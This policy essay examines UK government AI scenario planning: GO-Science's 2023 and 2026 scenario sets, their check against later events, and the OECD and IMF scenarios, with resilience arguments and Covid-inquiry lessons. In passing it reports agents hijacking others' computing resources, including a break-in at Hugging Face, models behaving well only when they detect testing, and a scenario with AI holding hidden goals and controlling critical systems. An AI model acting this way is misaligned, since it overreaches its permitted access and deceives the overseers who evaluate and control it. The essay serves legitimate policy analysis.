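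The opposite approach is to rely less on warnings. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) presents the case for this from *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, written by three researchers with support from Mila, a Montreal research institute. The guide recommends making society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and preserving the ability to adapt. For example, we may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. A hospital that has tested its backups and can work on paper for a week is better off however much attacks increase, and nobody has to detect a dangerous model first.

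RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) similarly argues that resilience should be the central goal of AI policy, and criticises governments for waiting to see what happens.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trigger for licensing would prevent 80 per cent of the harm if licensing started in time. That requires testers to notice the danger (a 70 per cent chance), enough time to remain (60 per cent) and the government to act (70 per cent). The chance of all three is about 29 per cent, so the trigger would prevent about 24 per cent of the harm on average. Resilience measures that reliably prevent 30 per cent would do better, unless the trigger's chance of working rose above 37.5 per cent. With that chance still at 29 per cent, using both would prevent about 46 per cent of the harm on average.

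This comparison favours resilience only where society can recover from the harm. Backups help a hospital after a cyberattack, but they would do little against a new pandemic, and society could not recover if people permanently lost control of AI. For those dangers, a government has more reason to pay for early detection and standby powers, even though the trigger may well fail.

Resilience measures can also take years to put in place, as with replacing a hospital's old computers or expanding vaccine production, so a government that waits for a trigger to fire before starting loses most of the benefit. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* observes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because they find it easier to justify interventions aimed at AI companies than ones aimed at society at large. It warns that if this continues, governments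 may be forced into restrictions on AI that are more burdensome and less effective.

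## Government AI scenarios in use

The British government's Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, built one set of scenarios for AI in 2030 in 2023 and another in 2026. Outsiders can compare the older set with what has happened since. GO-Science wants departments to use both sets to stress-test proposed policies, by imagining each policy operating in each scenario and noting where it fails.

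### How officials built the 2023 scenarios

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) builds its scenarios from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The team consulted more than 70 experts and grouped 27 uncertainties into these five. They then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations, and removed the combinations that seemed inconsistent. Experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five most diverse and interesting.

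- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** open-source developers release highly capable agents, which cause accidents and help attackers.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** big companies' specialised systems automate many jobs.
- **AI "Wild West":** many countries and companies run moderately capable systems, and fraud spreads.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife Edge:** a big company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence, and nobody can test it fully.
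- **AI Disappoints:** progress slows and investors leave.

A vote for variety does not measure how likely a scenario is. A scenario counted as "plausible" if the experts generally felt it could happen. Betz would want the stronger standard of showing that the scenario is consistent with what we know. Some experts thought the outcomes in the Knife Edge scenario were implausible by 2030, while others thought the scenario worth planning for.

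The scenarios include no new British policy, so that officials can use them to test possible policies. GO-Science also deliberately left out any largely benign future. The team prepared the scenarios quickly for an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, but the government didn't publish them until April 2025, 15 months after the date on the cover.

### Checking them against events

For each of the five scenarios, the team listed events in 2025 that would lead to it. Comparing these lists with what happened shows which scenario the world began moving towards, though the lists weren't predictions.

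| Scenario | What leads to it in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts chip supplies, so open-source developers learn to use less computing power | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January, without such a disruption |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes companies towards specialised systems | Companies spent heavily on data centres and kept improving general systems |
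| AI "Wild West" | Cheap, advanced AI from authoritarian states goes on sale worldwide | Chinese companies took the lead in openly released models |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A new architecture ends fears that progress will stall | Training models to reason before answering brought large gains on the existing architecture |
| AI Disappoints | Investors pull out, causing a brief financial crisis | Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |

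The events in the "Wild West" scenario came closest to what happened, and those in "AI Disappoints" were furthest from it. "AI Disappoints" also set too low a floor for capability. In that scenario, AI in 2030 still struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close supervision, but by February 2026 AI's time horizon on software tasks had already reached about 12 hours.

Two of the 2023 team's more alarming ideas were agents that hijack other people's computing resources to reach their goals, and evaluators who can't tell whether a model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. The team placed both in the late 2020s, but versions of both had appeared by mid-2026. In the scenario, open-source developers released the dangerous agents while the big companies lagged behind, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. A department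 that had used this scenario to prepare only for open-source AI would have missed the risk from the big companies.

Taken one uncertainty at a time, the scenarios mostly covered what happened. That is an easy test, because a set that covers both extremes of five uncertainties will contain almost any outcome somewhere, and GO-Science had said that the real future would mix elements of all five scenarios. No single scenario combined AI this capable with strong Chinese competition and serious accidents inside the leading companies. A harder test is whether an official who had prepared for the five scenarios would have been ready for 2026, but nobody recorded enough about what officials prepared to tell.

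Some of the evidence behind the scenarios is also out of date. The 2023 team took a three-month fall in visits to ChatGPT's website as one sign that casual interest was slowing, but by late 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. The team also cited an estimate that good text for training models might run out as early as 2026. According to the newer set, public text may run out before 2030.

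### What changed in 2026

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the method but revises the uncertainties. Reviewers had pointed out that how widely firms use AI is separate from how it affects jobs, so the team added job losses as a sixth uncertainty. The team scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. In the table, a high score for access means that many companies compete and their best models are widely available, and a high score for security means that AI stays under control and misuse is limited.

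| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(The scores are rough. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, not a 3.)

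Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates in Take-Off. An annex compares each scenario with its predecessor:

- Slow Burn replaces AI Disappoints, because the team now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even here, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.
- Open Frontier replaces the "Wild West" and says more about the benefits of open models.
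- Augmented Growth is new. Most workers keep their jobs and real wages rise, which is much closer to the kind of future that the 2023 team had ruled out on principle.
- Transformation Economy replaces AI Disrupts the Workforce. Its adoption score rose from 3 to 5, since AI can't cause widespread job losses unless many firms use it.
- Take-Off merges the two most advanced of the older scenarios. The safety score of the Knife Edge scenario fell from 4 to 1, and the AI now has hidden goals and controls critical systems.

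The 2023 team treated a self-improving superintelligence as a "wildcard", possible but not likely by 2030. Three years later, one of the five main scenarios includes something close to it.

The new lower bound may become outdated as quickly as the old one. On the slower trajectory, AI in 2030 can do software tasks that take a person days. GO-Science quotes a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks AI can complete. At that rate, task length would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to 24 hours, or three working days, by September 2026. The team's other figures imply faster growth, with task length rising from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is a doubling about every three months.

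The same problem affects the scenario in which progress "continues", where AI in 2030 does tasks that take a month or longer. Recent trends would reach that point before then. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it would reach 160 hours, about a working month, in spring 2028. If it doubles every three months, it would do so in early 2027. GO-Science rightly warns that software tests are a poor guide to messier work, so the scenario could still be about right for most office jobs. But an official responsible for cybersecurity should not assume that "continues" means progress at the current trend.

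The scenarios also diverge late. In both slow scenarios progress slows only after 2028, and in Transformation Economy and Take-Off the largest changes begin in 2029. A government that needs four years to pass a licensing law has to start before it can tell which scenario it is in. GO-Science tells departments to ask what they would need to measure to find out, but doesn't list indicators. It also dropped the dated turning points and added an outlook to 2040, which will make these scenarios harder to check in 2028 than the old scenarios were in 2025.

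### The combinations that are missing

Six uncertainties with five levels each allow 15,625 combinations, so any five scenarios leave out nearly all of them. Two of the omissions matter a great deal for AI policy.

In the scenarios where progress continues at its present pace, security scores 4 or 5. AI is poorly controlled only in those where progress has slowed and open models have spread, or where progress has accelerated. A department could therefore test its policy against all five scenarios without considering the case that arguably best describes 2026, in which leading companies make steady progress but can't fully control their systems.

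The scenarios also omit a future in which AI is very capable but few firms use it much. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. Yet only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and at those firms less than a third of employees did. GO-Science admits that high capability could coexist with low adoption, and that AI might then displace fewer workers. An employment ministry needs to test that case, because a large retraining programme could start years before most of its intended trainees lose their jobs.

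Even with these gaps, the scenarios add something that a choice based only on the speed of progress leaves out, which is who controls the technology. Consider how a British licensing law and a British testing institute might fare in three of them:

| Scenario | Who controls the best AI | Licensing law | Testing institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Frontier | Many companies, with Chinese systems dominant outside the US and Europe | Hard to enforce on models that anyone can download | Can examine open models closely, but can't stop their release |
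| Transformation Economy | Two American companies | Only two companies to license, but Britain depends on them and has little leverage | Needs the companies' cooperation |
| Take-Off | A partnership between the US government and American companies | Has little effect on the most dangerous systems | Gets limited access several months after the US government |

In Take-Off, British testers may see the most dangerous model only after the Americans have been using it for months. Testing capacity may therefore be a less safe choice than it looked when the only question was how fast AI would advance. A government that wants its testing institute to work in that future would have to negotiate earlier access now, while it still has something to offer. It can decide to do this without estimating how likely Take-Off is, because an access agreement would also be useful in Transformation Economy.

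### Four trajectories, two scenarios and no probabilities

In February 2026 the OECD set out four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. It intended them as a baseline for studying later developments and their effects. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, uses them for its range of plausible futures.

The OECD's scenarios include the possibility that AI stops improving, whereas AI keeps improving in all five British scenarios. The OECD's are also simpler, because they describe only AI's capabilities. That may be enough for a testing agency deciding how many staff to hire, but an employment ministry also needs to know about adoption.

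The evidence GO-Science collected gives reason to take every trajectory seriously, but calling them all plausible can hide how much that evidence varies in strength. Measured trends in computing power and test results support continued progress. The case for a slowdown rests on forecasts that data, computing power or investment will run short, and the forecast date for data has already been pushed back once. A long stall would probably require present methods to have some basic limitation, which researchers suspect but haven't demonstrated. Acceleration depends on AI taking over AI research. Companies already use AI to speed up parts of that work, but the annex cites only one or so concrete cases of AI enabling even a moderate breakthrough.

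GO-Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its scenarios. The usual reason is sensible, since officials who are told which future is most likely may ignore the rest. But the wording still implies likelihoods. One key finding is that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated", which makes Open Frontier, where many companies compete, seem less likely. Readers may also assign their own probabilities. Someone who gives each scenario equal weight would put the chance of acceleration at 25 per cent with the OECD's set and 20 per cent with the British one, though the evidence about AI is the same.

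The International Monetary Fund's advice to governments in April 2026 used only two scenarios. Two are easier to explain to a cabinet, but a pair of extremes can miss a different outcome between them. In the British set, growth rises modestly in Slow Burn and rapidly in Take-Off, but falls in Transformation Economy, which lies between them, because unemployed people spend less and the profits go abroad. A finance ministry that tested its budget only against slow and very rapid progress would miss the one scenario in which AI slows growth.

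### Has any decision changed?

GO-Science, which produced the scenarios, says that departments have used them widely and that they are in regular demand, but it doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. No published evaluation or audit appears to identify one either. The demand shows that officials find the scenarios useful, but they could be using them for anything from redesigning a programme to running an exercise at a staff away day.

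The best-documented use is by the Department of Health and Social Care. Its officials took three of the five scenarios, extended them further into the future, and asked how each would affect patients, staff, care and equality. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry, analysed the transcripts, and used the results to improve the scenarios. The work was careful, but the published account doesn't mention a decision that drew on it.

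The department also narrowed the range of scenarios by assuming that AI would be highly capable, which removed Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It reasoned that the strategic question was how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. In the earlier example with invented losses, dropping the slow future was enough to change the regret rule's choice from building testing capacity to licensing. A health service also has a practical reason to keep a slow scenario. One that trains fewer administrators because it expects AI to do their work will be short of staff if AI still needs regular human help in 2030.

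The 2023 project measured public reactions to the five scenarios in two workshops with 32 people. Participants ranked safety above everything else and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. They had expressed more concern than excitement even before they saw the scenarios, but GO-Science concedes that the scenarios probably helped make the risks easier to imagine, since it had designed them to emphasise problems. The workshops are therefore weak evidence of what the public would think after seeing a more balanced set.

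Collecting better evidence would take little extra work, because the guidance for stress tests already asks officials what they need to start, stop or adapt. If departments wrote down their plans before the exercise, published their answers afterwards and reported a year later on what they had done, an auditor could check whether anything had changed. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, but the auditor could at least ask officials why they made them.

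### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The best-documented official test of scenario planning in Britain comes from public health. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, examined how the country had prepared for a pandemic in its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024).

For years, the government had planned mainly for pandemic influenza, using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version planners considered realistic. Its 2011 strategy assumed that a new flu would spread whatever the government did. Planners therefore concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead, and gave little thought to stopping the disease.

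Britain faced a coronavirus that people could pass on before they had symptoms, and at first there was no vaccine or proven drug against it. The country suddenly needed mass testing, large-scale contact tracing and rules for keeping people apart, but had made few plans for any of them. The inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that its reputation as one of the best-prepared countries in the world had been dangerously mistaken.

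In its 2017 public risk register, the government estimated that pandemic flu might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and that a new infectious disease other than flu might kill up to 100. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000, which was within the range for flu. But the plan based on that range was of little use, because it assumed the wrong way of responding.

Hallett recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios. She wanted them to assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and to consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to deal with its consequences.

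More scenarios might not have been enough, though. In 2016 British health officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, and the exercise raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. The government didn't build a system that could do either on a large scale, so rehearsing for roughly the right kind of disease made little difference to what the country could do four years later.

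An inquiry also has the benefit of hindsight. The same plan might have looked reasonable if a severe flu had arrived instead. Nobody can rerun 2020 with a wider range of scenarios, so the report can't show how many lives they would have saved.

The lesson about relying on one scenario applies only partly to AI, because British officials already have five and GO-Science doesn't present any of them as the worst case to plan for. But GO-Science wants the whole government to use the set as a shared baseline. This would make departments' plans more consistent, but would also give them all the same blind spots, such as a future with steady progress and weak security. Pandemic planners had SARS, MERS and several flu pandemics to learn from, and they still concentrated on the wrong disease. AI planners have no comparable history, which is a reason to expect larger gaps in their scenarios.

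The lesson about rehearsals whose findings go unused applies more fully to AI, because it doesn't depend on the kind of risk. A department can finish a stress test knowing that British testers may not get access to the most advanced models, just as health officials finished their 2016 exercise with questions about quarantine. The test's value depends on whether someone then has the job, the budget and a deadline for getting that access.
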